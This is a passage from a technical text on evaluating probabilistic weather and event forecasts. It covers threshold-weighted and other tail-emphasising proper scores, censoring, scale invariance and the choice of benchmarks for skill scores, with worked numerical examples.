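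Allen suggests that weighted scores may have less power than unweighted ones to distinguish two forecasts, but that any difference they detect is easier to interpret. A reasonable compromise is to fix the threshold users care about as the main one and add one or two lower thresholds as supporting evidence.

### Thresholds set by what can be observed

The data sometimes determine the threshold. For example, a flood forecast may predict when a river will first pass a danger level but cover only seven days. If the river has not passed that level by then, the evaluator knows only that the time is longer than seven days. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show that the twCRPS still works if the weight is 1 for times before the cutoff τ and 0 after it. The antiderivative of this weight is v(s) = min(s, τ), so the evaluator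 replaces any time later than τ with τ.

Suppose three of five ensemble members predict a flood after 60, 90 and 150 hours, and two predict none within 168 hours. Those two count as 168, so the score doesn't depend on what they would have predicted after that. If the flood comes after 100 hours, the members' mean distance from the outcome is 47.2 hours and half the mean distance between members is 23.52 hours. The score is the difference, 23.68 hours.

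The score is strictly locally proper for times before τ. Taggart and colleagues show this by applying a localization theorem that other researchers proved in 2025 to a cutoff that is the same for every case. Random cutoffs, such as those caused by patients dropping out of a medical study, need different methods.

Computing the CRPS only for products that have already failed is improper. Taggart and colleagues showed this by simulating 10,000 products whose time to failure is the sum of three random parts, averaging 3, 2 and 1 months. Two forecasters knew the first two parts. One also knew the correct distribution of the third, while the other assumed that it averaged only half a month. After four months, 21% of the products had failed. When the CRPS was computed for those products alone, the forecaster with the wrong assumption had the lower, and therefore better, score (0.237 against 0.315).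 This is the forecaster's dilemma again, because the evaluation includes only early failures.

The other is survival-CRPS, which applies the full CRPS if the event happened before the cutoff τ and only the part up to τ if it did not. The weight on times beyond τ is therefore 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, a dependence the evaluator must avoid. With a cutoff of two months, the pessimist won here as well, by 0.005 to 0.007. Under the twCRPS with cutoffs of 6 and 12 months, the correct forecaster won.

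A cutoff also limits what forecasters can usefully report. No score can reliably elicit the expected time to an event from data cut off at τ, because two distributions may agree up to τ and still have different means. Quantiles can be scored if they are capped at τ, but capping discards information. With a six-month cutoff, two forecasters' 90th percentiles both became exactly six months in about 97% of cases. One forecaster knew more than the other, but Taggart and colleagues could not show this with 10,000 cases and needed 500,000.

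The score was also applied to two ensembles of river forecasts for eight places in the Nepean–Hawkesbury catchment in Australia. For more than 81% of the 665 forecast issue times, the river did not pass even the minor flood level within seven days. The 12-member ensemble still scored better than the 32-member one, with 3.29 hours against 3.74 for minor floods and 0.62 against 0.82 for moderate ones.

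### Reading score curves

Since any single threshold is partly arbitrary, evaluators should plot the mean Brier score and the mean twCRPS at many thresholds. For sites with different climates, the horizontal axis can show the quantile level instead of the temperature. Biegert and colleagues did this for 101 levels, from the lowest value in the archive to the highest. The ranking of their four weather models changed little across these levels, which is good evidence that the result did not depend on the choice of threshold.

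Curves that cross need more care. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, one forecaster knew only the first part of the time to failure but had the right distribution for the rest. Another knew the first two parts but overestimated the third, at 3 months instead of 1. The mean twCRPS up to each cutoff was:

| Cutoff | Knows less, well calibrated | Knows more, predicts too late |
|---|---|---|
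| 6 months | 0.440 | 0.380 |
| 12 months | 0.920 | 0.943 |

The ranking flips because the late forecaster has the lower Brier score for thresholds up to about 6.5 months and the higher one beyond 7. A maintenance engineer who must decide whether a part will last four months should therefore use the late forecaster, and one with a ten-month horizon should use the other. Reporting only the 12-month total would lead the first engineer to choose the wrong forecaster.

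The twCRPS curves do not cross where the Brier curves do, because the twCRPS adds up Brier scores over a range of thresholds. When the Brier curves cross, the late forecaster still has the lead it accumulated at shorter times, and the twCRPS curves cross only after its higher Brier scores at later thresholds cancel that lead. For heat, the scores accumulate from the hottest threshold down. If method A has the lower Brier score at every threshold above 41 °C and method B at every threshold below, A's twCRPS is lower at t = 41 °C and for some distance below it. The Brier curves therefore suit a user with a known threshold, and the twCRPS curves suit a group of users whose thresholds all lie above t.

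A crossing at the far right of the plot, where few events remain, may be due to chance. Printing the number of exceedances along the axis lets readers see where the data are sparse.

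## Other proper scores that emphasise the tail

The twCRPS assigns weights to outcome values and measures errors by squared differences in probability. Other proper scores suit evaluators who care more about the upper end of each forecast distribution, or about the ratio between two small probabilities. These scores can rank the same forecasts differently.

### Weighting quantiles instead of outcomes

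The quantile of a forecast at level α, written F⁻¹(α), is the value that the outcome has a forecast probability α of not exceeding. The quantile score penalizes a stated quantile q by

QS_α(q, y) = 2(1{y < q} − α)(q − y)

An outcome above q costs 2α for each degree of distance and an outcome below q costs 2(1 − α), so stating a high quantile too low is a much more expensive mistake than stating it too high. Integrating this score over all levels gives the ordinary CRPS. Gneiting and Ranjan added a weight u(α) on the levels, which gives the quantile-weighted CRPS:

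qwCRPS(F, y) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of u(α) QS_α(F⁻¹(α), y) dα

For the running ensemble, the levels contribute as follows:

| Levels α | Forecast quantile (°C) | 37 °C day | 42 °C day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 36 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 39 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 41 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 43 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| All (the CRPS) | | 1.44 | 1.64 |

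With a weight of 1 above level 0.6 and 0 below, only the two hottest members count, and the score is 0.72 °C on the 37 °C day and 0.32 °C on the 42 °C day. The twCRPS above 40 °C reverses the order, with 0.24 °C on the 37 °C day and 1.04 °C on the 42 °C day. On the 37 °C day, the two hottest members were 4 and 6 °C too high, and clipping at 40 °C reduces those errors to 1 and 3 °C.

Subtracting 20 °C from every member and from the outcome leaves the quantile-weighted score unchanged but reduces the twCRPS above 40 °C to zero. The quantile-weighted score therefore penalises errors at the upper end of every forecast, even on mild days. It can also miss errors near the threshold. If a forecast gives a 90% chance of exceeding 40 °C, its upper 40% is entirely above that temperature, and the score does not depend on how the forecast distributes the lower 60%. Holzmann and Klar (2016) point out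 in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* that the region being judged depends on the forecast.

The quantile-weighted CRPS suits a user who always plans for the same quantile, such as a grid operator who keeps enough power in reserve to cover 95% of the forecast distribution of demand. The twCRPS better suits a railway whose track buckles at a fixed temperature. Allen and colleagues note that an evaluator could also weight both outcomes and quantile levels.

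### Scores that use the density

The logarithmic score of a full predictive distribution is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density. To adapt it to the tail, Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, proposed the censored likelihood score. For a threshold t it is

- −ln f(y) if the outcome is above t
- −ln F(t) if it is not

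The score uses the forecast density at the outcome if the outcome is above t, and only the total forecast probability at or below t otherwise. For a normal forecast with mean 41 °C and standard deviation 1 °C, and t = 40 °C, the penalty is 2.92 for an outcome of 43 °C and 1.84 for any outcome at or below 40 °C.

The penalty on ordinary days makes the score proper. An earlier working paper, *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (2008), shows that without this penalty, a Student t distribution with fatter tails can score better than a correct normal forecast on every outcome that counts towards the score.

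The censored likelihood is much more sensitive than the twCRPS to the shape of the far tail. Suppose two forecasts both give a probability of 0.001 to temperatures above 45 °C, but one has a tenth of the other's density at 48 °C. If the observed temperature is 48 °C, their censored likelihood scores differ by ln 10, or about 2.3. Their twCRPS values differ by at most about 0.006 °C, out of a penalty of roughly 3 °C or more.

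Like the ordinary logarithmic score, this score has the drawback that it does not reward a forecast for placing probability near the observed value, as the twCRPS does. A density also has units, so switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds ln 1.8, about 0.59, to the penalty on every exceedance day. This changes the ratio of two forecasts' scores but not the difference between them.

An ensemble has no density, so we have to estimate one. The R package that Allen extended does this by placing a small smooth curve on each member and averaging the curves. The penalty depends on the width of the curves. For the running ensemble on the 42 °C day, it is 2.3 with normal curves that have a standard deviation of 1 °C, and 6.2 if the standard deviation is 0.3 °C. This ensemble has only five members, but larger ensembles have the same problem in the tail, where few members fall.

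Lerch and colleagues describe a score that needs only F. It keeps the integral of the twCRPS but replaces the Brier score at each threshold with the logarithmic score. Under this score, the running ensemble's penalty above 40 °C on the 42 °C day is 0.92 + 1.61 + 0.22 = 2.75. On a 49 °C day it is infinite, because the ensemble gave no probability to temperatures above 43 °C.

### Severity without occurrence

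Diks and colleagues also proposed the conditional likelihood score. It is zero unless the outcome exceeds t, and then it is

−ln [f(y) / (1 − F(t))]

Dividing by the exceedance probability turns the forecast into its distribution given an exceedance. Holzmann and Klar extended this to any proper score S. With F_w for the forecast distribution after multiplying by the weight and rescaling, their score is

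w(y) S(F_w, y)

Allen and colleagues call such scores outcome-weighted. They are proper because they also rescale the forecast, whereas averaging an ordinary score over the extreme days is improper. A forecaster who believes G expects the lowest penalty when F_w equals G_w, and reporting G achieves this.

Some scores that emphasise the tail depend only on its shape, so they give the same score to forecasts with the same tail shape, even if those forecasts assign different probabilities to an exceedance. For example, two forecasts might both predict that if the temperature exceeds 40 °C, the excess will be exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 °C, but one gives a 40% chance of an exceedance and the other 80%.

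| Score | 37 °C day, p = 0.4 | 37 °C day, p = 0.8 | 42 °C day, p = 0.4 | 42 °C day, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Outcome-weighted CRPS (°C) | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.51 | 1.61 | 2.61 | 1.92 |
| twCRPS above 40 °C (°C) | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 0.62 |

The conditional likelihood and the outcome-weighted CRPS give the two forecasts the same score every day. A forecaster who gave a 100% chance of exceedance every day would also score the same. That can be acceptable when a separate model forecasts occurrence and the evaluator wants to compare only models of the excess. Used as an overall tail score, either rule would not penalise false alarms.

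To account again for whether the threshold is exceeded, Holzmann and Klar add a strictly proper score for the exceedance probability. Adding the binary logarithmic score to the conditional likelihood gives exactly the censored likelihood; in the table, for example, 1.69 − ln 0.4 = 2.61. They also discuss a variant by Pelenis that gives the exceedance probability less influence. On the 37 °C day its penalty is p, so the two forecasts score 0.4 and 0.8.

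Adding a score for occurrence is less natural with the CRPS. The Brier score has no unit and the outcome-weighted CRPS is in degrees, so switching to Fahrenheit would change the balance between occurrence and severity. The evaluator has to choose that balance, whereas in the twCRPS the weight function determines it.

Outcome-weighted scores are also difficult to use with ensembles. If no member is above the threshold, as is common for rare events even with 50 members, there is no conditional distribution to score. Allen recommends these scores only if the weight is positive everywhere or the events are not rare, which rules out most record-breaking heat.

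### Local propriety and censoring

Holzmann and Klar call a weighted score localising if two forecasts that agree wherever the weight is positive always get the same score. With a weight of 1 above t, all four scores in the table are localising, but only the twCRPS and the censored likelihood are also strictly locally proper.

The conditional likelihood and the outcome-weighted CRPS are proportionally locally proper, meaning a forecast reaches the lowest expected score if it matches the true distribution above t up to a constant factor. This explains the ties in the table. The definitions do not apply to the quantile-weighted CRPS, because its weight is not a function of the outcome.

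The twCRPS is not localising when the weight is 1 between two limits and 0 elsewhere. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* solves this problem with censoring. The evaluator replaces every outcome outside the limits with a single marker, moves all the forecast probability from outside the limits onto that marker, and then applies the original score. With the logarithmic score, this gives the censored likelihood.

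The CRPS is computed from distances, so the marker must be a number. For a region above t the natural choice is t itself, and censoring is then the same as clipping. For a band, the method splits the outside probability between the two limits in the same proportion for every forecast. In the earlier example (limits of 40 and 42 °C), the running ensemble and its altered version had twCRPS values of 0.20 and 0.52 °C on the 37 °C day. With an even split, both score 0.52 °C. A forecast receives the same penalty for any outcome outside the band, whether it is 37 or 45 °C. This is appropriate for a tuber grower who only needs to know whether the temperature will suit the crop, but not for a user on whom cold and heat have different effects.

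Censoring also applies to scores other than the CRPS and the logarithmic score, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose an extra score for occurrence. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* tested whether censoring separates forecasts better than conditioning does, in one case using six methods for forecasting daily temperatures in the Netherlands, with weights on the hottest days. A statistical procedure removed methods until it could no longer tell the rest apart. A smaller remaining set means that the score discriminated more sharply, but not necessarily that it kept the best method. For forecasts one day ahead, conditional scores left sets 1.92 times as large on average as censored scores did. When the conditional scores included a logarithmic score for the exceedance, the ratio was 1.29 one day ahead and 0.96 three days ahead. Most of the advantage of censoring in this test therefore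 came from scoring whether the threshold was exceeded, which the added score also does.

### Scale dependence

Since the CRPS and the twCRPS are in the unit of the outcome, they grow with its variability. Consider a coastal station where summer maxima are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and an inland station where it is 4 °C. Each station's threshold is its own 90th percentile. Suppose a forecaster always gets the mean right but may state a standard deviation twice as large as the true one. The expected scores, including those of a scaled version of the twCRPS defined below, are:

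| Spread doubled at | twCRPS, coast | twCRPS, inland | twCRPS, mean | Scaled, coast | Scaled, inland | Scaled, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither station | 0.045 | 0.179 | 0.112 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Coast only | 0.074 | 0.179 | 0.127 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Inland only | 0.045 | 0.297 | 0.171 | −0.21 | 1.02 | 0.41 |

The same proportional error raises the twCRPS four times as much inland as on the coast. In a larger network, a method that doubled the spread at three such coastal stations would score better than one that doubled it at a single inland station.

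*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) defines a score as locally scale invariant if a small forecast error proportional to the scale of the true distribution receives the same penalty whatever that scale is. The logarithmic score has this property. For such errors, the CRPS penalty grows in proportion to the standard deviation, and the squared-error penalty in proportion to the variance.

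To carry the idea over to the tail, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, studied the scaled weighted CRPS. Written as a penalty, it is

swCRPS(F, y) = E|v(X) − v(y)| / E|v(X) − v(X′)| + ½ ln E|v(X) − v(X′)|

Here v is again the clipping function, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The ratio measures the error relative to the forecast's spread above the threshold. The logarithm penalises a larger spread, which discourages forecasters from inflating it to reduce the ratio. For the running ensemble on the 42 °C day, the score is 1.6/1.12 + ½ ln 1.12 = 1.49.

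In the two-station example, the same mistake now carries a penalty of 0.54 at either station. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of annual maxima at two sites, one twice as variable as the other. Errors at the more variable site had more influence on the twCRPS, while errors at the two sites had almost equal influence on the scaled score. They proved that the invariance holds for the distribution above a high threshold but not for the whole forecast. The censored likelihood has the same property.

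Whether equal treatment is desirable depends on the use. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that infrastructure adapts to local conditions, so accuracy about extreme rain matters as much in a region of small extremes as in a region of large ones. But if harm depends on the number of degrees above 40 °C, an error of 4 °C is worse than an error of 1 °C. The scaled score also loses the link between the twCRPS and users' total regret. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* gives a counterexample to its own proposal, in which the data are counts from countries of different sizes and invariance would give individuals in small countries more importance.

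Dividing by the forecast's own spread is also risky for rare events. Suppose a forecast gives a 0.001 chance of exceeding 40 °C, with the same exponential excess as before, and the temperature reaches 42 °C. The twCRPS is about 2 °C and the censored likelihood score is 8.6, but the scaled score is about 497, so one such day could decide the whole comparison. If no ensemble member is above the threshold, the spread is zero and the score is undefined. An evaluator who only wants to balance the stations can instead divide each station's twCRPS by a constant fixed beforehand, such as its climatological standard deviation. The score stays proper and, in the example, penalises the two errors equally.

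### The scores side by side

In this table, every score except the quantile-weighted CRPS has a weight of 1 above t and 0 below.

| Score | Input | Judges | With ensembles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twCRPS | F above t | Occurrence and severity | Exact and always finite | Barely reacts to the far tail, and variable sites dominate the mean |
| Quantile-weighted CRPS | Upper quantiles of F | The upper end of each forecast, not exceedance of t | Exact and always finite | Counts mild days as much as dangerous ones |
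| Censored likelihood | Density above t and the total probability below it | Occurrence and severity | Needs an estimated density and may be infinite | No credit for near misses |
| Conditional likelihood | Density above t, rescaled | Severity only | Needs an estimated density and fails if no member is above t | Ignores false alarms |
| Outcome-weighted CRPS | F above t, rescaled | Severity only | Undefined if no member is above t | Ignores false alarms |
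| Scaled weighted CRPS | F above t | Occurrence and severity, relative to the forecast's spread | Undefined if no member is above t | Huge penalties when a rare event occurs |

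## Skill scores against a benchmark

A mean twCRPS of 0.02 °C does not by itself show whether a forecaster did well. A skill score relates it to the mean score of a benchmark, a reference forecast that the evaluator scores on the same cases:

skill = 1 − (mean score of the forecast) / (mean score of the benchmark)

Gneiting and Raftery give a more general formula, the improvement over the benchmark divided by the improvement an optimal forecast would have made. An optimal forecast puts all its probability on the value that occurs, so its Brier score and twCRPS are both 0, and the general formula reduces to the one above.

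### Reading the number

A skill of 1 means that every forecast was certain and right. A skill of 0 means that the forecast had the same mean penalty as the benchmark. A negative skill means that its mean penalty was higher, so users would have been better off with the benchmark. Skill has no lower limit. A forecast with half the benchmark's mean penalty has a skill of 0.5, and one with twice the benchmark's has a skill of −1. If method A has a skill of 0.25 against method B, then B has a skill of −0.33 against A.

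A forecast with a skill of 0.25 has an average penalty 25% lower than the benchmark's. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, uses a benchmark temperature forecast that is wrong by 2 degrees on average. A forecaster with a skill of 0.25 would then be wrong by 1.5 degrees on average.

A Brier skill score of 0.25 means that the forecaster's mean Brier score is 25% lower than the benchmark's, not that 25% more forecasts are correct. Suppose a station exceeds its threshold on 200 of 10,000 days. A forecaster gives a probability of 0.265 on 755 days, including all 200 exceedances, and 0 on the rest. This forecaster's skill score against a constant forecast of 0.02 is 0.25. But if both forecasts are converted to yes or no at a 50% cutoff, both are "no" every day and correct on 98% of days.

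Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers a 25% cut in the mean absolute error easy to understand, but a 25% cut in a squared error much less so. If users' cost-loss ratios are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a Brier skill score of 0.25 means 25% less total regret. For any other group of users the reduction may be larger or smaller, so Wheatcroft argues that a change in the Brier score need not bring a proportional change in usefulness.

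The formula also requires a score whose best possible value is 0. The logarithmic score of a density has no lower limit, and the ratio is meaningless when scores are negative. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the conditional likelihood score under a smooth tail weight was −0.043 for the perfect forecaster and −0.028 for the unconditional forecaster. Lower is better, so the perfect forecaster scored better, but its skill under the formula is 1 − 0.043/0.028 = −0.54. Evaluators should report the difference between such scores instead.

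### Climatology as the benchmark

The most common benchmark for an exceedance is climatology, which always forecasts the base rate π. Its expected Brier score is π(1 − π). If the evaluator takes the base rate from the cases being scored, this is the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition, and the skill becomes

Brier skill = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

For the invented record of 100 summer days, this is (0.0525 − 0.0045)/0.16 = 0.30. Recalibrating the forecasts raises it to 0.33.

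For a rare event with π = 0.02, the benchmark score is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Several forecasts compare with it as follows:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Skill over climatology |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and right every day | 0 | 1 |
| 0.265 on about 7.5% of days, 0 otherwise, as above | 0.0147 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.02 (climatology) | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Always 0, or always 0.04 | 0.0200 | −0.02 |
| A certain "yes" on 2% of days picked at random, otherwise a certain "no" | 0.0392 | −1 |
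| Always 1 | 0.98 | −49 |

Each of the last four forecasts gives the same probability every day, yet their skill ranges from 0 to −49. Some meteorologists have wanted an equitable score, one that gives every constant forecast the same expected value. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that no score averaged over separate cases can be both proper and equitable. The two properties conflict because a proper score's expected penalty must vary with the constant forecast p, reaching its minimum at the true probability. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important.

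An ensemble can have negative skill even if its only fault is its size. If its M members are random draws from climatology, sampling noise multiplies the expected score by 1 + 1/M, so the skill is −1/M, or −0.2 for five members and −0.02 for 50. Some evaluators remove this penalty by scoring the benchmark as if it were also an ensemble of M members. Fair scores also remove it.

For the twCRPS, the climatological benchmark is the distribution of the outcomes themselves. Biegert and colleagues give its mean score over n cases as

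(1/(2n²)) Σ Σ |v(yᵢ) − v(yⱼ)|

where v is the clipping function. This is half the mean absolute difference between two clipped outcomes. It follows from the clipping formula, because the benchmark's draws and the outcomes now come from the same set of values. The average distance between a draw and an outcome is then the same as the average distance between two draws, and subtracting half of it leaves half.

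For example, suppose eight of ten days stay below 40 °C and the other two reach 41 and 43 °C. After clipping, the outcomes are eight values of 40 °C, one of 41 and one of 43. The distances between the outcomes in each pair add up to 8 × 1 + 8 × 3 + 2 = 34 °C, or 68 °C when each pair is counted in both orders. The benchmark's mean score is 68/200 = 0.34 °C, so a forecaster with a mean twCRPS of 0.255 °C over these days has a skill of 0.25.

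The twCRPS skill is an average of the Brier skills at the separate thresholds, each weighted by the product of the threshold's weight and the benchmark's Brier score there. As in the score itself, the thresholds just above t dominate. Suppose the benchmark's mean Brier score is 0.0196 from 40 to 41 °C, 0.0080 from 41 to 42 °C and 0.0030 from 42 to 43 °C, and a method's Brier skill in these ranges is 0.30, 0.15 and −0.20. If thresholds above 43 °C contribute nothing, the method's twCRPS skill is 0.21, even though its forecasts are worse than climatology from 42 to 43 °C.

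### How much skill is attainable

Wheatcroft argues that a skill of 0.25 should not be read as a quarter of the achievable improvement over the benchmark. A skill of 1 requires the forecaster to know the outcome, whereas even the best possible forecast of a chaotic system from imperfect observations is a probability distribution. A fairer denominator would be the gain that the ideal probability forecast would make over the benchmark, but outside simulations nobody knows the ideal forecast.

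In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster's skill relative to the unconditional (climatological) forecaster is the highest expected skill possible with the same information. Calculated from the published means, this skill is about 0.19 by CRPS and about 0.05 by twCRPS for values above 1.64. The second figure is very rough, because rounding alone means it could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.10.

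Since the simulation's distributions are known, the expected scores can also be calculated without sampling noise:

| Score | Perfect forecaster | Climatology | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score at 0 (the median) | 0.196 | 0.250 | 0.22 |
| CRPS | 0.461 | 0.564 | 0.18 |
| Brier score at 1.64 | 0.0425 | 0.0480 | 0.11 |
| twCRPS above 1.64 | 0.0189 | 0.0206 | 0.08 |

The forecaster has the same information in every row, but the skill falls towards the tail, so a method with a CRPS skill of 0.18 and a twCRPS skill of 0.08 hasn't necessarily failed on extremes. Under the smooth weight, which also counts thresholds below 1.64, the published means of 0.053 and 0.062 give a skill of 0.15. Skills from different scores, thresholds or weights are therefore not directly comparable.

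### What each benchmark makes the number mean

A benchmark is meant to show whether a forecast scored well because it was good or because the weather was easy to predict. The verification guide hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, lists three unskilled references: random chance, persistence (the assumption that current conditions will continue) and climatology. Evaluators also use older models and rival systems, and the choice of benchmark can completely change the result.

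Take the forecaster with a mean Brier score of 0.0147 on an event with π = 0.02, and suppose that hot days cluster, so that half of all exceedances are followed by another exceedance the next day. The scores of the older model and the rival are invented:

| Benchmark | Its Brier score | Skill of the 0.0147 forecaster | What a positive skill shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random "yes" on 2% of days | 0.0392 | 0.63 | Very little, since climatology also beats this benchmark |
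| Persistence: a certain "yes" after an exceedance, otherwise a certain "no" | 0.0200 | 0.27 | The forecaster did better than repeating today's weather |
| Climatology: always 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.25 | The forecaster could tell some days from others |
| Persistence with probabilities: 0.5 after an exceedance, 0.01 otherwise | 0.0149 | 0.01 | The forecaster knew more than whether today was hot |
| The service's previous model | 0.0155 | 0.05 | The new model is an improvement |
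| A rival system | 0.0140 | −0.05 | The forecaster beat the rival (here it did not) |

The rule in the fourth row, which needs only today's thermometer reading, has a skill of 0.24 over climatology, so nearly all of the forecaster's 0.25 could have come from noticing that it was already hot. Climatology is an easy benchmark for forecasts one day ahead, but it is harder to beat ten days ahead, when the clustering of hot days helps much less.

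Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that no unique absolute benchmark exists, since the same system may have negative skill against climatology and positive skill against random probabilities. They suggest requiring a forecast to beat the best unskilled forecast. For the Brier score, the best unskilled forecast is a constant probability, though not necessarily the historical base rate. They add that evaluators could avoid the word "skill" and compare the scores of different systems directly.

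A stronger benchmark is more useful for judging whether an extra processing step is worthwhile. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2020) tested statistical corrections to forecasts of two heat-stress indices at 1,459 European stations. Earlier work had shown that the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble beat climatology up to ten days ahead, so positive skill over climatology would have been weak evidence that the corrections helped. The benchmark was the ensemble after two simple adjustments, which corrected for the difference in altitude between the model's terrain and the station and added random noise to each member to represent local variations that the model grid cannot resolve. Skill over this benchmark measures what the more elaborate methods add, and they improved the forecasts significantly up to day six.

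When the benchmark is another forecasting system, a change in skill may come from either system's performance. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared several machine-learning ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at thresholds increasingly far beyond the historical record. They warn that skill can grow because the benchmark gets worse. For heat far beyond the record, part of the growth came from ECMWF's ensemble forecasting such events too often. Positive skill in their study means an improvement over that ensemble, and they make no claim about skill over climatology.

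### When climatology is a poor benchmark

Van Velthoven and colleagues chose a rival system as their benchmark because a climatology built from past values gives new records zero probability. Under the logarithmic score, a single new record makes the climatology's mean penalty infinite. Every forecast with a finite mean penalty then has a skill of 1, so the benchmark can't distinguish between such forecasts.

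Under the Brier score, a climatology that gives new records zero probability is hardly any easier to beat than one that gives them their true probability. For an event with a true probability of 1 in 600, always forecasting 0 has an expected score only about 0.2% higher than always forecasting 1 in 600. But positive skill against the zero forecast means only that the forecaster did better than someone who ruled out new records, which is a weak claim to make for a warning system. To give new records some probability, an evaluator can fit a smooth distribution to past extremes or take one from climate model runs, and the benchmark then depends on the assumptions behind the distribution's tail.

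The benchmark's score can also be zero or nearly zero, which makes the skill score undefined or numerically unstable. For example, if no outcome in the evaluation passes the threshold, a climatology built from those outcomes scores exactly 0. For this reason, Biegert and colleagues left out some grid points when they mapped the twCRPS skill of a weather model above the historical 99th percentile.

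A single small exceedance is almost as bad. Suppose a cool station has 700 daily cases, and the temperature passes 40 °C once, by 0.1 °C. The benchmark's penalties add up to about 0.1 °C. A forecaster who got that day exactly right, but gave a 20% chance of 42 °C on two other days, has penalties of 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 °C. The skill is then −0.6, so two modest false alarms make an excellent forecaster look much worse than climatology.

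Low variability has a similar but milder effect. Biegert and colleagues found that skill at short lead times was generally smallest in the tropics. They attribute this to the lower variance of tropical weather, which leaves less room to improve on climatology.

### Sample climatology and historical climatology

The evaluator can take the climatology from the cases being scored or from earlier years. The sample version is harder to beat because its frequency b is calculated from outcomes that no forecaster knew in advance, and no other constant probability has a lower Brier score over those cases. A historical base rate π has a mean Brier score of b(1 − b) + (π − b)².

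Suppose a station exceeded its threshold on 2% of past summer days and on 5% of days in the summer being evaluated. The sample climatology scores 0.0475 and the historical climatology scores 0.0484. A forecaster with a mean score of 0.0480 has a skill of −0.01 against the first and 0.01 against the second. A forecaster who knows that the climate has warmed can have positive skill against the historical benchmark without being able to tell one day from another. Knowing about the warming may deserve credit, but the evaluator should say which of the two abilities the skill score measures.

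The sample climatology has a larger advantage in small samples. With n independent cases, its expected Brier score is π(1 − π)(1 − 1/n), which is 10% too low for ten cases and 0.1% too low for a thousand. Its expected twCRPS is reduced by the same factor. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, recommend estimating climatology from a long independent record or, if none exists, separating the cases that define the climatology from those used for scoring.

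The benchmark and the forecast should also have comparable access to the outcomes. Biegert and colleagues studied models that issue a single value, and they converted each value into a probability distribution using a statistical fit to the same year they scored it on. The fit can always do at least as well as the sample climatology on those data, so their skill scores could not fall below 0. The absence of negative values on their maps is therefore not evidence about the models.

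### False skill from pooling places and seasons

Evaluators often combine cases from many stations to get enough exceedances. If they compute one base rate for all the stations, forecasters get credit for knowing which stations are hot.

Hamill and Juras showed that a benchmark pooled across different climates can make forecasts with no skill appear skillful. They imagined a planet with two islands, where temperatures have means of +α and −α and a standard deviation of 1, and the event is a temperature above zero. Each day's forecast was an ensemble of 100 random draws from the island's own climatology, so the true skill was zero. The pooled frequency of the event is 0.5, which gives a benchmark score of 0.25. With α = 1, the event occurs on 84% of days on the first island and 16% on the second, and the ensembles score about 0.135 on each. The apparent skill is therefore 0.46, and it approaches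 1 as the islands become more different.

False skill and real skill are both smaller for rare events. Suppose a valley station passes 40 °C on 10% of summer days and a hill station on 0.2%, with the same number of days at each. The pooled base rate is 5.1%, which gives a benchmark score of 0.0484. A forecaster who always forecasts 10% in the valley and 0.2% on the hill scores 0.0460, a skill of 0.05. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster's twCRPS skill was only slightly higher.

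Pooling seasons has the same effect. If the threshold is a station's 99th percentile for the whole year and all exceedances fall evenly within the three summer months, their frequency is 4% in summer and 0 in the other months. A forecast based only on the date scores 0.0096, against 0.0099 for a constant forecast of 1%, so its skill is 0.03. The benchmark used by Biegert and colleagues does not account for the season, so part of every model's skill in their study comes from the seasonal cycle. This raises all the skill scores but does not favour one model over another.

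A second problem remains even when each station has its own climatology. If the evaluator adds up the scores of the forecast and of the benchmark over all stations before taking the ratio, stations with a higher benchmark score count for more. Suppose a method has a skill of 0.30 at the valley station and none on the hill:

| Calculation | Skill |
|---|---|
| One pooled base rate for both stations | 0.33 |
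| Each station's own climatology, scores added before taking the ratio | 0.29 |
| Each station's own skill, then the average | 0.15 |

In the second row the valley's benchmark score is 0.09 and the hill's is 0.002, so the hill has almost no influence. Hamill and Juras found the same effect in a variant of their planet where the forecasts were good on only one island. As temperatures there became more variable, the event became more common on that island, and the combined skill rose even though the correlation between forecasts and outcomes stayed at 0.9.

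The effect can be large on real data. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of United States rainfall forecasts with the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts that is 1 for perfect forecasts and about 0 for random ones. For more than 5 mm of rain in a day, the score calculated over all grid points together was about 0.415. When they sorted the grid points into six classes by how often such rain falls, scored each class separately and averaged the results, it was about 0.28. They noted that most grid points had scores well below 0.415.

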